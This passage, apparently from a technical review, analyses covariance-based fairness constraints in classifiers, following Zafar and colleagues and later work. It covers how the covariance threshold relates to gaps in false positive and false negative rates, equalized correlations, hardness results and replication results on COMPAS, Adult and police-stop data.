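One of the synthetic datasets in the 2017 paper satisfies this condition by design. It has two features and four normal distributions, one for each combination of group and label, all with the same spread. The groups differ only in the second feature, which averages 3 higher in group 1 whatever the label. A linear score that leaves out z can match the groups only by giving that feature a weight of zero. The FNRs then match too, which explains why constraining only the FPR also removed the difference in FNR in that experiment. The first feature averages 2 for positive labels and −1 for negative labels, with a variance of 5, so a cut-off halfway between them should be right about 75% of the time, and Zafar and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.75. The identity predicts the method's success on this dataset, but that success is little evidence of how the method performs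 on data where the spreads differ.

A designer could also try to make the spreads equal. Olfat and Aswani (2017), in *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines*, do this for the linear proxy, which they call "fairly weak". They derive the proxy from a limit Δ on the difference in rates of positive decisions by replacing the step functions with straight lines. This gives a limit of M·(Δ − 1) on the difference in mean scores, where M is the largest size a score can have. Setting that limit to zero corresponds to Δ = 1, which permits any difference in rates, so equal mean scores alone guarantee nothing about the decisions.

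To fix this, they also constrain the difference between the groups' score variances. If the scores are normal, equal means and equal variances make the two distributions identical, so the rates match at every cut-off. For equal opportunity, they apply both constraints to the true positives only. The variance constraint is non-convex, so they too need a convex-concave procedure that may stop at a local optimum.

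Olfat and Aswani tested this on 200 synthetic points, generated with a different spread in each group. With the mean constraint alone, the groups' score distributions remained different, and with both constraints they were almost identical. They also used data on 6,497 wines, with colour as the sensitive attribute, and on 1,000 German loan applicants, comparing renters with owners. A small penalty on the difference in variance often improved both fairness and accuracy, while a large one usually reduced accuracy. They measured fairness as the largest gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions at any cut-off, so the experiments support matching the spreads but do not show how much doing so would help equalise error rates.

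### Equalized correlations

Woodworth and colleagues, who note that Zafar and colleagues prove no guarantees about how fair the trained classifier will be, call their own weaker condition "equalized correlations". It also uses covariances, but of the scores of everyone instead of only those of misclassified people. It requires

Cov(d, z)·Var(y) = Cov(d, y)·Cov(y, z).

Dividing by Var(y) shows that the condition limits the covariance between score and group to the amount explained by their separate relationships with the true label. If group 1 has a higher base rate, a good score will be higher on average in that group, and the condition allows this. For the eight invented people, the covariance between score and group is 0.31, but the label explains only 0.10 of it, so the scores violate the condition.

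For a linear model, this condition is a single linear equation in the weights, so the problem is convex if the loss is. If the loss is squared error, the designer doesn't need to retrain. Woodworth and colleagues prove that the best linear score satisfying the condition can be computed from the best unconstrained linear score, the person's group, and the variances and covariances of score, group and label. Correcting the score after training therefore gives the same squared error as training with the constraint, although the correction uses group membership at decision time.

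The guarantee on error rates is narrower. If the features, the sensitive attribute and the label are jointly Gaussian (every weighted sum of them is normally distributed), a linear score satisfies equalized correlations exactly when it is independent of the sensitive attribute among people with the same label. Such a score also satisfies equalized odds at every cut-off. Woodworth and colleagues stress that the equivalence generally fails for other data. The Gaussian assumption cannot hold strictly in the problem Zafar and colleagues address, because a group coded 0 or 1 and a yes-or-no label are not Gaussian.

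With a binary label, the condition requires a weighted sum of two differences to be zero. These are the differences between the groups' mean scores among true negatives and among true positives, and they can cancel. Suppose all scores are normal with standard deviation 1, and the four combinations of group and label are equally common. In group 0, the true negatives average −1.5 and the true positives 1.5. In group 1, the averages are −0.5 and 0.5. Group 1's mean is higher by 1 among the negatives and lower by 1 among the positives, so equalized correlations hold. Yet the FPR and the FNR are both about 7% in group 0 and 31% in group 1. The condition therefore misses this case, where the score predicts one group less well. Separate error covariance constraints for false positives and false negatives would detect it here because the standard deviations are equal.

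Woodworth and colleagues mention a stricter version, which requires the covariance between score and group to be zero among people with the same label. This rules out the cancellation, but it only makes the groups' mean scores equal within each label, so differences in the spread of scores can still produce unequal error rates.

### Why a fast and exact method is unlikely

Woodworth and colleagues compare a learner with the linear classifier that has the lowest hinge loss among those whose decisions have exactly equal error rates. The learner must come within 1/8 of that loss and keep the gaps in FPR and FNR below 1/8. They prove that even with this much slack, no algorithm can always do this in time polynomial in the number of features, assuming that a standard problem about random systems of parity equations is hard.

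The proof starts from a problem known to be hard under that assumption. In the data for this problem, some linear rule makes few mistakes, but finding any rule noticeably better than a coin toss takes too long. Woodworth and colleagues make these data group 1, a sixteenth of the population. Group 0 contains only two kinds of people, in proportions chosen so that the obvious rule for them has the same error rates as the best linear rule on the hard data. A learner must get group 0 about right to keep the overall loss low. It must then also be accurate on group 1 to keep the error rates nearly equal, which requires solving the hard problem.

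The result applies to any method that always finishes in polynomial time, whether it uses a covariance, another surrogate or a direct constraint. Under the same assumption, every such method must, on some data, leave a gap of at least 12.5 percentage points in one of the error rates or exceed the best fair loss by at least 1/8.

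## What does the covariance threshold control?

The covariance threshold c limits a difference in scores, so setting c = 0.01 does not limit the gap in error rates to one percentage point. The gap it allows depends on the relative sizes of the groups and on how far their misclassified people are from the decision boundary, and those distances are known only after the classifier has been trained.

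### From scores to percentage points

With the 2019 formula for false positives, a classifier that meets the threshold satisfies

|FPR0·m0 − FPR1·m1| ≤ c/(s0·s1),

where s0 and s1 are again the groups' shares of the true negatives. If both groups have the same mean error distance m, this becomes a limit on the gap itself:

|FPR0 − FPR1| ≤ c/(s0·s1·m).

Take c = 0.01, groups of equal size and m = 0.5. The limit is 0.01/(0.25 × 0.5) = 0.08, so one group's FPR can be 8 points higher than the other's. The same threshold allows very different gaps in other conditions:

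| Mean error distance m | Largest gap, equal groups | Largest gap, groups of 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 points | 44 points |
| 0.5 | 8 points | 22 points |
| 1 | 4 points | 11 points |
| 2 | 2 points | 6 points |

The threshold is looser when one group is small, because a small group contributes little to the covariance however badly the classifier treats it.

If the mean error distances differ, part of the gap is beyond the reach of c. The same identity gives

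FPR0 − FPR1 = Cov(z, g)/(s0·s1·m0) + FPR1·(m1/m0 − 1),

and c limits only the first term. Suppose group 1 has an FPR of 20% and its false positives are on average 1.5 times as far from the boundary as group 0's. The second term is then 10 points. With m0 = 0.5 and equal groups, a threshold of 0.01 allows group 0's FPR to be anywhere from 2 to 18 points higher, and a threshold of zero fixes the gap at 10.

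The gap that a given c allows also depends on the formula. The 2017 version averages over everyone, so if half of each group is truly negative, the same c allows twice the gap, or 16 points in the first example. Both papers also drop the factor 1/N when they write the problem out for the solver, but still call the threshold c. Zafar and colleagues had 2,639 people in their COMPAS training set, so applying c = 0.01 to the sum instead of the average would limit the covariance to about 0.000004.

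### Meeting the limit by shrinking the weights

Halving every weight in a linear model halves every score and the covariance, but no score changes sign, so every decision and both groups' error rates stay the same. Any such classifier, however unequal its error rates, can therefore meet any positive threshold if its weights are small enough. For the eight invented people, dividing every score by four changes the false-positive covariance from −0.28 to −0.07, but the FPRs are still 1/3 and 1/2. Only a threshold of exactly zero prevents this, except in the useless case where every weight is zero.

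Shrinking the weights raises the training loss, because logistic regression penalizes predictions that are less confident than the data justify. The increase is larger when the model predicts well. Suppose a classifier is right about two-thirds of people and gives everyone a score of 0.69 or −0.69, which corresponds to a probability of 2/3 or 1/3. Halving the weights halves the covariance and raises the average loss by only 2%, from 0.637 to 0.650. For a classifier that is right 95% of the time, with scores of 2.94 and −2.94, halving the weights raises the loss by 41%, from 0.199 to 0.280. The COMPAS regression, at 66.8% accuracy, is much closer to the first case. The solver looks for the combination of shrinking the weights and turning the boundary that raises the loss least, which usually includes some of each.

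Regularisation, a penalty on large weights that designers add to prevent overfitting, has an effect similar to tightening the threshold. A support vector machine includes such a penalty, and a constant, C, sets how much errors count relative to it. Zafar and colleagues tuned C once, for the unconstrained classifier, and reused it at every threshold, though they note that one could tune it separately for each. Separate tuning might improve accuracy, but it would change the scale of the scores from one threshold to the next, so values of the threshold, c, would no longer be comparable.

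One remedy is to divide the score by the length of theta, which gives the true geometric distance. The limit becomes

|Cov(z, g)| ≤ c × (length of theta),

and shrinking the weights no longer helps. For the linear proxy this would sacrifice convexity. The error proxy is not convex anyway, and its new limits are still differences of convex functions, so the convex-concave procedure could handle them. The threshold would then depend on the units of the features, such as whether age is in months or years, and it still would not be in percentage points.

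Another option is to limit a correlation, which also stays the same when the weights shrink. *Zafar's Linear and Logistic Regressions* (Scutari) documents an R function that does this for the linear proxy, with a limit between 0 (completely fair by this measure) and 1 (no constraint). A separate function applies the original covariance limit. A wrapper by the developer pfistfl, described in *Classification Fair Logistic Regression With Covariance Constraints Learner*, defaults to 0.05. For two groups of equal size, that lets their mean scores differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the scores are normal with equal spreads and the boundary lies midway between the means, the rates of positive decisions then differ by about 4 points. This default is meaningful across datasets, unlike any default for c, but it concerns positive decisions rather than errors.

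Liu and Zhao (2024), in *Empirical Likelihood for Fair Classification*, also looked for a replacement for covariance because c is hard to choose. They object that covariance "is not scale-free" and test the linear proxy on 2,000 synthetic points, with 30% held out for testing. Thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 had no effect, leaving an 18.8-point gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions. A threshold of 0.3 lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 84.3% and left a gap of 19.0 points, while 0.1 reduced the gap to 9.4 points. A designer could not have known in advance that only thresholds below 0.3 would narrow the gap.

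Liu and Zhao replace c with a significance level, α, between 0 and 1. Training must find weights for which a 1 − α confidence region for the covariance includes zero. Rescaling the scores rescales the region too, so shrinking them doesn't make the constraint easier to meet. In the same experiment, α = 0.2 gave a gap of 5.0 points at 84.2% accuracy, and c = 0.2 gave a gap of 12.4 points at 84.0%. But α has its own drawback, because its strictness depends on the sample size. For one fixed set of weights in their simulations, the average 95% interval was 0.291 wide with 100 people and 0.085 wide with 1,200. The same α therefore allows a larger covariance in a small dataset, where unfairness is already harder to detect.

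### How Zafar and colleagues set c

In their experiments, Zafar and colleagues first trained the classifier without a fairness constraint and measured its covariance, c*. They then set the threshold to c = a·c*, with a between 0 and 1. When there were several sensitive attributes, they computed a separate c* for each. Setting the threshold relative to c* gives the designer a sensible range, since any threshold above c* has no effect. It does not remove the scale problem, because halving the weights is one way to satisfy the constraint when a = 0.5.

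A value of c cannot be carried over from one dataset to another, as the plots in the 2019 paper show. The paper tests the linear proxy on the Adult data, which record whether 45,222 people earn over $50,000, and on the Bank data, which record whether 41,188 clients took out a term deposit. The sensitive attribute is gender in Adult and being aged 25 to 60 in Bank. Unconstrained logistic regression produced almost the same gap in positive decisions on both, 18 and 19 points, yet the plots run to a covariance of about 0.4 for Adult and 0.1 for Bank. Most of the difference comes from the sizes of the groups. Women make up 32% of the Adult data, but people outside the age range make up only 5% of the Bank data, so the product of the group shares is 0.22 for Adult and 0.05 for Bank. A threshold of 0.1 would seriously constrain the Adult classifier but hardly affect the Bank one.

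Tightening the covariance threshold reduced disparities between groups in experiments. On the synthetic data in the WWW paper, the two groups' FPRs converged as a fell to zero, while accuracy declined steadily. On the Adult and Bank data, a lower covariance went with a smaller gap in positive decisions, and the curves for training and test data nearly coincided. In 2019, Zafar and colleagues also plotted the error proxies, using COMPAS and records of 5,832 police stops in New York. The gaps in FPR and FNR shrank with the covariance, but on COMPAS the correspondence between zero covariance and equal rates was, in their words, "not completely strict". The covariances in those plots reach only about 0.05 and 0.06, so a threshold of 0.1, though it looks small, would have had no effect.

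None of these results gives a general formula for converting c into a measure of fairness. The AISTATS paper describes the link between c and the legal 80% rule as "only empirically observed", and says that an exact mapping would be hard to derive because it depends on the classifier and the data. For error rates, the identity gives an exact relationship for any one trained classifier, but it contains m0 and m1, which change whenever the weights do. A smooth downward curve on one dataset therefore may not hold on another, so the designer has to draw a new curve for each dataset.

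### The tolerance of a direct constraint

The WWW paper first states the training problem with a direct constraint, in which the error rates may differ by at most ε. It then replaces the difference in error rates with the covariance, and ε with c, without explaining how c relates to ε. An ε of 0.05 allows a difference of at most 5 percentage points on the training data, whatever the model, the scale of its scores or the sizes of the groups, so a regulator could write that limit into a rule.

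One could convert ε into c by setting c = ε·s0·s1·m. For a 5-point tolerance with equal groups and m = 0.5, this gives c = 0.00625. But m is a guess before training. If training shrinks the weights until m is 0.25, the same c allows a 10-point gap, and if m0 and m1 come out different, no choice of c guarantees a gap within 5 points. Retraining with the measured m would correct for the smaller m but not for a difference between m0 and m1.

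### Limiting the loss instead

A designer who cannot say how much covariance is acceptable may know how much predictive performance to give up. For disparate impact, Zafar and colleagues therefore offer the problem in reverse:

minimise |Cov(z, d)|, subject to L(theta) ≤ (1 + γ)·L(theta*),

where theta* is the set of weights that the unconstrained classifier learned and γ is the extra loss allowed, so γ = 0.05 means 5% more. They say that γ = 0 gives the greatest fairness possible with no loss in accuracy. Where only one set of weights minimises the loss, as is usual in logistic regression, γ = 0 simply returns the unconstrained classifier.

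Although γ has no units, lowering the covariance by shrinking the weights is equally possible in the reverse problem. For the classifier that is right two-thirds of the time, γ = 0.022 allows enough shrinkage to halve the covariance without changing any decisions. At γ = 0.09, the limit permits weights of zero, which bring the covariance to zero by putting everybody in the positive class.

A finer version caps the loss separately for each person. On the Bank data, the ordinary constraint equalised the rates by taking positive predictions away from the youngest and oldest clients, which a bank looking for customers would not want. Individual caps let Zafar and colleagues keep all of those clients whom the unconstrained classifier had accepted. The classifier then accepted more people from both groups, but was less accurate than the single-cap version at the same level of disparate impact.

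They offered the reverse problem only for disparate impact, because the business necessity clause belongs to that doctrine and because of the solver limitation described earlier.

### Choosing c in practice

Since c has no fixed meaning, the designer should treat it as a setting to tune and judge the result by the error rates:

1. Split the data into training, validation and test sets. Train without a fairness constraint and record the error covariance c* on the training set.
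2. Retrain at a series of thresholds from c* down to zero, keeping the features and the regularisation the same. Check each time that the solver met the constraint.
3. On the validation set, measure the accuracy and both groups' FPR and FNR. Record the mean error distances as well, since they show whether the scores are shrinking.
4. Choose the most accurate classifier whose gap is within the tolerance, stated in percentage points.
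5. Measure the chosen classifier's gap once more on the test set, because picking the best of many results makes the validation figure look too good.

Small samples make step 3 unreliable. If 30% of the COMPAS data were held out, the validation set would contain about 454 black and 384 white defendants who did not reoffend. With FPRs near 25%, the standard error of the gap would be 3 points, too large to distinguish a 2-point gap from a 5-point one with a single split. It helps to average over several splits, as Zafar and colleagues did. For the correlation version of the linear proxy, R-universe's listing for *fairml 0.9.1* includes functions for cross-validation and for plotting models against their tuning parameters.

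The sweep may also show that no threshold works, because a gap remains even at c = 0. The designer can then aim for a covariance other than zero, since the two limits need not be symmetric around zero. The convex-concave procedure works equally well if the limits enclose, for example, 0.02, the covariance of the classifier in the previous section that had equal FPRs of 15.9%.

The error-rate class in fairensics turns any single number into a threshold of zero, so a sweep over single numbers solves the same problem every time and produces a flat curve. A user could mistake this for evidence that c has no effect. To set a false positive threshold of 0.01 for an attribute named race, the user must pass a nested dictionary such as {"race": {1: {0: 0, 1: 0.01}}}, where the first 1 selects false positives and the inner dictionary holds the two groups' numbers.

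The disparate impact class in fairensics takes an argument with the same name and uses a single number unchanged. The library's class for the reverse problem has a different error, which is only in the documentation. The documentation gives the limit as (1 − γ) times the original loss, which no classifier could meet for a positive γ, but the code correctly uses 1 + γ.

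## How large were the remaining gaps in the original experiments?

In the experiments by Zafar and colleagues, the covariance constraint removed much of the difference in error rates but seldom all of it. On the COMPAS data, it reduced the gap in FNR between black and white defendants from 30 percentage points to 11 in the 2017 paper, and from 29 points to 3 in 2019 with the corrected formula. When Zafar and colleagues constrained both error rates, the largest remaining gap was 14 points in FPR, on a synthetic dataset.

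Both papers report results for logistic regressions, averaged over five random splits into training and test data. The 2017 paper used half of the data for training, and the 2019 paper used 70% of its real data. Neither paper reports how much the results varied between splits.

Zafar and colleagues ran their method with and without z among the features. They compared it with the post-processing of Hardt and colleagues, which gives each group its own cut-offs, and with a simple baseline of their own. The baseline retrains the classifier with increasingly heavy penalties on the misclassified people in the group with more errors. In 2019 they added a comparison with a 2018 method by Donini and colleagues, a support vector machine with a constraint meant to equalise FNRs.

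In this section, a gap is group 0's rate minus group 1's, in percentage points. For the real data, that is the rate for black people minus the rate for white people.

### Synthetic data

Each synthetic dataset has 10,000 points with two features, drawn from four normal distributions. In the simplest dataset, only the FPRs differ between groups. Without a constraint, the 2019 classifier had an FPR of 25% for group 0 and 4% for group 1, an FNR of 15% for both, and an accuracy of 85%. With the constraint's threshold set to zero and z left out of the features, the FPRs moved to 15% and 10%, and accuracy fell to 82%. Group 0's FPR was still one and a half times group 1's, though Zafar and colleagues describe the rates as equal. If the covariance was zero at those rates, group 1's false positives must have been, on average, one and a half times as far from the boundary as group 0's.

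The 2017 paper reports a gap of only 2 points on the same design, at 80% accuracy. The change of formula cannot explain the difference, because both groups have a base rate of 50%, and the two formulas then impose the same constraint at zero. The difference must come from the random draw, the threshold or the point where the solver stopped. Rerunning the test would not show which, because the published settings contain at least one misprint. The covariance matrix for group 0's true negatives is not symmetric, although every covariance matrix must be. With the stated means, any linear classifier that matched the other reported error rates would also flag more than half of those true negatives, rather than the reported 25%.

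The method did best on the dataset where the groups differ only by a shift in one feature. In 2019, constraining only the false positive rate reduced the gaps in both error rates from 18 points each to 2 points or less.

It did worst on a one-sided dataset, in which group 0 has both the higher FPR and the higher FNR. The 2019 results, again without z as a feature, were:

| Constraint | Accuracy | FPR, group 0 / group 1 | FNR, group 0 / group 1 |
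|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 30% / 7% | 26% / 13% |
| FPR only | 76% | 22% / 26% | 33% / 13% |
| FNR only | 74% | 69% / 5% | 13% / 12% |
| Both | 58% | 80% / 85% | 2% / 1% |

Constraining only the FNR nearly tripled the gap in FPR. To miss fewer of group 0's actual positives, the classifier has to label more of the group positive, including many actual negatives. Most of the increase comes from the goal of equalising only the FNRs rather than from the use of covariance. Zafar and colleagues used post-processing to pursue the same goal on this design in 2017, and a 41-point gap in FPR remained.

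Constraining both rates produced a classifier that classifies about 90% of people as positive. Its error rates are similar across groups because it gives most people the same decision, and its accuracy is only 8 points better than giving everyone the same decision. In 2017, the same method on the same design kept 69% accuracy, with gaps of −1 point in FPR and 6 points in FNR. The 2019 solver may have stopped at a poor local optimum. The two runs may also have solved different problems, because the 2017 paper does not state which threshold it used for this comparison.

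### COMPAS and police stops

The 2019 paper adds records of pedestrians whom New York police stopped in 2012 on suspicion of carrying a weapon. The positive class is people without a weapon, so a false negative is an unarmed person whom police would stop if they followed the classifier. Because 97% of the pedestrians were unarmed, an ordinary classifier labeled almost everyone unarmed. Zafar and colleagues therefore kept equal numbers of armed and unarmed people, 5,832 in all, each described by 19 features.

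With constraints on both error rates, the results on real data were:

| Data | Method | Accuracy | FPR gap | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 2017 | No constraint | 66.8% | 18 | −30 |
| | Covariance, race a feature | 66.1% | 3 | −11 |
| | Post-processing | 64.5% | −1 | −1 |
| COMPAS, 2019 | No constraint | 66.4% | 18 | −29 |
| | Covariance, race a feature | 65.4% | −2 | −3 |
| | Post-processing | 63.2% | 2 | 1 |
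| Police stops, 2019 | No constraint | 75.1% | 27 | −12 |
| | Covariance, race a feature | 72.6% | 7 | 7 |
| | Covariance, race left out | 64.2% | 5 | 4 |
| | Post-processing | 72.2% | 2 | 6 |

In Zafar and colleagues' 2017 experiments on COMPAS, constraining one error rate at a time worked no better. Constraining only the FPR left an FPR gap of 6 points, twice the FPR gap left by constraining only the FNR. Constraining only the FNR left an FNR gap of −10 points.

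The 2019 COMPAS figures are much better than those in the 2017 paper. The covariance method came within 3 points of equality on both error rates and was 2.2 points more accurate than post-processing. Anyone who cites only the 2017 paper will therefore underrate the method.

Leaving race out of the features avoids disparate treatment, but on the police-stop data it lowered accuracy by more than 8 points and narrowed the gaps only slightly. The paper reports no such comparison for COMPAS, where race was always a feature.

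Donini's method appears only with a constraint on FNR. On COMPAS, it left an FNR gap of −9 points at 64.9% accuracy, compared with −1 at 65.6% for the covariance method and 1 at 65.4% for post-processing. On the police stops, Donini's method left a gap of −4 at 73.7%, and post-processing left 4 at 73.4%. The covariance method left 0 at 74.3% with race as a feature and −7 at 70.5% without it. With race as a feature, the covariance method had the smallest FNR gap on the stops and tied with post-processing for the smallest on COMPAS. All of these classifiers had FPR gaps of 14 to 22 points on the stops.

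The data are too limited to show whether a gap of 3 points is really larger than a gap of 1. The balanced police data contain only 160 unarmed white pedestrians, so each test set has about 48, and the FNR for white pedestrians has a standard error of about 6 points in a single split. The FNR gap on COMPAS in 2019 has a standard error of about 4 points. Averaging five splits reduces these errors, but less than averaging five independent samples would, because the splits reuse the same people. The 11-point gap from 2017 is too large to dismiss as sampling error.

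### Was the training set too small?

Zafar and colleagues suggested that the 2017 gaps on COMPAS were probably due to the small training set of 2,639 people. They argued that the covariance estimate is unreliable when there are few examples for each feature. Post-processing would suffer less because it works on a single number per person, the score. They expected better results with more data.

The paper's synthetic results count against this explanation. On the one-sided dataset, the version with z as a feature left gaps of 14 points in FPR and 6 in FNR, at 77% accuracy. That dataset had only three features and 5,000 training points, nearly twice as many as COMPAS. Chance cannot explain the 14-point gap, because each test set had about 1,250 true negatives per group, which puts the standard error of the FPR gap below 2 points.

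The version without z, trained on the same number of points, left gaps of −1 and 6 at 69% accuracy. The version with z could have produced the same classifier by giving z a weight of zero. If both runs used the same threshold, the solver returned a different classifier because it had a lower loss and still met the covariance limit, despite its far larger FPR gap, and more data would not change that.

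The 2019 plots for COMPAS support the same conclusion. Zafar and colleagues found that the gaps on training and test data matched closely, and concluded that the constraints did not seem to overfit. If a poor estimate of the covariance were the problem, the gap would be small on the training data, where the constraint applies directly, and larger on the test data.

The base-rate error in the 2017 formula explains the COMPAS gaps better. The ratios calculated earlier were an FPR 1.28 times as high for black defendants and an FNR 1.34 times as high for white defendants. If the overall rates stayed at their unconstrained levels, about 27% for FPR and 41% for FNR, these ratios would produce gaps of about 6 points in FPR and −12 in FNR. The measured gaps were 3 and −11, in the same directions and of roughly the same size.

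If this explanation is right, the gaps should also shrink once the formula is corrected, as they did in 2019. That evidence is not conclusive, because the training set grew at the same time, to about 3,700 people, and the code behind the 2017 results may not have used the printed formula. Running the 2019 formula on the 2017 splits would separate the effect of the correction from that of the larger training set, but neither paper includes this test.

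In 2019, Zafar and colleagues repeated the small-sample explanation, that a very small group can make the estimate poor, and added outliers as another cause. In their example for the linear proxy, five of six women score −1 and the sixth scores 5, so the women's mean score is zero, the same as the men's. The covariance is zero, yet 17% of the women and 50% of the men receive a positive decision. More data of the same kind would not close this gap. Zafar and colleagues suggest removing outliers before training, but the normal distributions discussed earlier show that a gap can remain even without outliers.

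### Similar accuracy at a given level of fairness

In both papers, Zafar and colleagues defend the method by arguing that it is about as accurate as post-processing at a given level of fairness, provided both methods are allowed to use the sensitive attribute z. On this view, post-processing's smaller gaps come with lower accuracy.

The COMPAS results support them. In 2017, post-processing that equalised only the FPRs left gaps of 2 and −8 points at 65.9% accuracy, close to the covariance method's 3 and −11 at 66.1%. Closing both gaps then cost post-processing another 1.4 points of accuracy. The simple baseline did about as well, though, with gaps of 1 and −9 at 66.0%, so the result does not show any special merit in the covariance. (The baseline was unreliable elsewhere. On the police stops with both constraints, it left gaps of −71 and 95 points.)

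The police-stop results support the defence less well. The FPR gap was 5 points smaller with post-processing than with the covariance method using race as a feature, and accuracy was only 0.4 points lower.

A comparison at equal fairness also doesn't show how small each method can make the gaps. Suppose a regulator allows a gap of at most 5 points in each error rate. None of the constrained COMPAS classifiers in the 2017 paper would have passed, since their FNR gaps ran from 10 to 14 points, whereas post-processing would have passed easily. On the one-sided dataset, post-processing left gaps of 2 and 0 points at 67% accuracy. The covariance method with z was 10 points more accurate, but its FPR gap of 14 points would have exceeded the limit.

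Zafar and colleagues made one comparison at matched fairness themselves, using the gap in rates of positive decisions on the Adult data. The linear proxy, with gender as a feature, reduced the unconstrained gap of 18 points to 9 at 83.9% accuracy, and post-processing reduced it to 1 point at 82.8%. When they relaxed the post-processing cut-offs to allow a similar gap, that method reached 84.0% accuracy with a gap of 7 points, slightly better than the proxy on both measures. The training set had more than 31,000 people, so a shortage of data does not plausibly explain the proxy's 9-point gap. On the Bank data, the two methods were almost level, with gaps of 1 and 0 points and accuracies of 90.8% and 90.9%.

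Including z as a feature seems to have widened the remaining gap on Adult, as it did on the one-sided dataset. Without gender as a feature, the gap in positive decisions on Adult shrank nearly to zero along with the covariance. A weight on z can easily satisfy the covariance limit, but it does not reduce differences in how the groups' scores are spread.

### Later replications

In *Through the Data Management Lens*, Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2021) ran the published code of Zafar and colleagues on three datasets, using its recommended settings and excluding the sensitive attribute as a feature. The table gives accuracy, then the sizes of the gaps in FPR and FNR, averaged over five-fold cross-validation. The sensitive attribute is race for COMPAS and sex for the other two datasets.

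| Data | No constraint | Error covariance | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68%; 25 and 14 | 61%; 3 and 0 | 62%; 7 and 9 |
| Adult | 84%; 8 and 9 | 82%; 2 and 7 | 78%; 7 and 10 |
| German credit | 77%; 15 and 6 | 75%; 9 and 8 | 71%; 9 and 7 |

The constrained classifier must have predicted that hardly anyone in COMPAS would reoffend, which makes its nearly equal error rates less impressive, because a classifier that gives everyone the same prediction automatically has equal error rates across groups. In this study, a positive prediction means that the defendant will not reoffend. The classifier gave a positive prediction to practically everyone who did not reoffend, and only 55% of its positive predictions were correct, which is about the share of such people in the data. (The reported accuracy of 61% is slightly higher than those two figures allow.) Predictions were also nearly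 uniform on the one-sided synthetic dataset in 2019. A small gap is useful only if the classifier still distinguishes between people, so the gap should always be read together with the accuracy and the error rates themselves.

On Adult, the constraint worked well for FPR but reduced the FNR gap only from 9 points to 7. Adult is more than six times the size of COMPAS, which is further evidence against the small-sample explanation. Islam and colleagues also trained each method on Adult samples of different sizes, and most methods gave stable results with about 1,000 or more training points. On the German credit data, the FNR gap rose by 2 points under the constraint, but a change of that size could easily be chance in a dataset of 1,000 applicants.

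Post-processing left larger gaps in the experiments by Islam and colleagues than in the papers by Zafar and colleagues. On the Adult dataset, it was worse than the covariance method on accuracy and both gaps. Islam and colleagues used a different implementation, so the advantage of post-processing in the original comparisons may depend partly on the code.

Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, also reran the method on Adult, with separate constraints on FPR and FNR. They measured fairness as the lower group's rate divided by the higher group's, so 1 means equality. The ratio of FPRs was 0.30 without a constraint and 0.39 with the FPR constraint, so one group's FPR was still more than two and a half times the other's. The ratio of FNRs moved further from equality, from 0.87 without a constraint to 0.61 with the FNR constraint.

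These figures do not show the best the method could do, because for this comparison Celis and colleagues chose among the trained classifiers by the share of positive predictions that are wrong, not by FPR or FNR. Post-processing scored only 0.40 in the same table, though it can equalise FPRs almost exactly on the data used to set its cut-offs.

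## Which models and data widen the gap, and do closer surrogates help?

The residual gap depends on the classifier and the data as well as on the formula. In 2020, Lohaus and colleagues examined several constraints that replace the 0/1 step with a simpler function, including both proxies by Zafar and colleagues. They warned that such constraints can leave a classifier very unfair, and this applies especially to flexible models. Other researchers have since tried surrogates that follow the step more closely. These have narrowed the gap in positive decisions, but few experiments have tested them on error rates.

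### Shifting the decision boundary

A linear model usually includes an intercept, b, a constant that is part of every score. Raising b moves the boundary so that more people receive a positive decision. As Lohaus and colleagues prove, however, b has no effect on the linear proxy:

Cov(z, d + b) = (1/N) × the sum, over everyone, of (z − z̄)·(d + b)

= Cov(z, d) + (b/N) × the sum, over everyone, of (z − z̄),

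and the last sum is zero because z̄ is the mean of z.

Training therefore sets b using only the loss, although b can determine whether the groups' rates match. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores with the same mean, and the standard deviation is 2 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. The covariance is zero wherever the boundary is. If the boundary is at the common mean, half of each group receives a positive decision. If it is 2 above the mean, 15.9% of group 0 and 2.3% of group 1 receive one.

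The error proxy does depend on b, because moving the boundary changes which people the classifier gets wrong and how far they are from the boundary. But the proxy can move toward zero while the gap in error rates grows. For the eight invented people, lowering every score by 2.5 moves the false-positive covariance from −0.28 to −0.06 but widens the gap in FPR from 17 to 50 points, because group 0's only false positive disappears and group 1's remains.

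A general rule explains this. Raising every score slightly moves each false positive farther from the boundary by the same amount, so a group's product FPR·m grows at a rate equal to its FPR. The slope of the covariance with respect to b is therefore

s0·s1·(FPR0 − FPR1).

If the covariance is negative and group 1 has the higher FPR, lowering all scores brings the covariance closer to zero. So training can satisfy the constraint partly by giving fewer people in both groups a positive decision, whether or not this narrows the gap. For false negatives, raising all scores has the same effect. This may help explain why the constrained COMPAS classifier in the study by Islam and colleagues gave almost everyone the same prediction.

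### Equal mean scores among true positives

In 2018, Donini and colleagues adapted the linear proxy for equal FNRs by limiting the difference between the groups' mean scores among people whose true label is positive. Lohaus and colleagues show that, apart from the restriction to one label, this constraint differs from the linear proxy only by a constant factor. It is also one half of the stricter version of equalized correlations that Woodworth and colleagues mention.

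For a linear model, this constraint is convex, so it is easier to optimise than the error proxy. But it includes people whom the classifier gets right, so raising a true positive's score from 2 to 4 changes the constraint without changing the FNR. The intercept cancels out of this constraint too.

Donini and colleagues offer a guarantee that Zafar and colleagues do not. Let sign(d) be 1 for a positive score and −1 for a negative one. The gap in FNR is half the difference between the groups' average signs, and the constraint uses scores in place of signs. The error from this substitution is at most

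Δ = ½ × (|average of sign(d) − d in group 0| + |average of sign(d) − d in group 1|),

with both averages taken over the true positives. The gap in FNR is then no larger than the difference in mean scores plus Δ. For example, if every true positive scores 0.2 in group 1 and −0.2 in group 0, the mean scores differ by only 0.4, but the gap in FNR is 1, the largest possible. Here Δ is 0.8, so the guarantee correctly allows for a gap that large.

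Lohaus and colleagues find the guarantee unhelpful because Donini and colleagues calculate Δ only after training, when they could count the classifier's false negatives directly. Donini and colleagues do not limit Δ during training because such a limit is not convex. The guarantee would be more useful if Δ were known to be small for a whole class of models, but Lohaus and colleagues doubt that such a class exists.

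### Flexible models

The models in the experiments by Lohaus and colleagues score a person by a weighted sum of that person's similarities to as many as 1,000 training examples. With a linear kernel, this is an ordinary linear model. With a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, similarity falls with distance, so training can change the scores of a small cluster of people while barely changing anyone else's.

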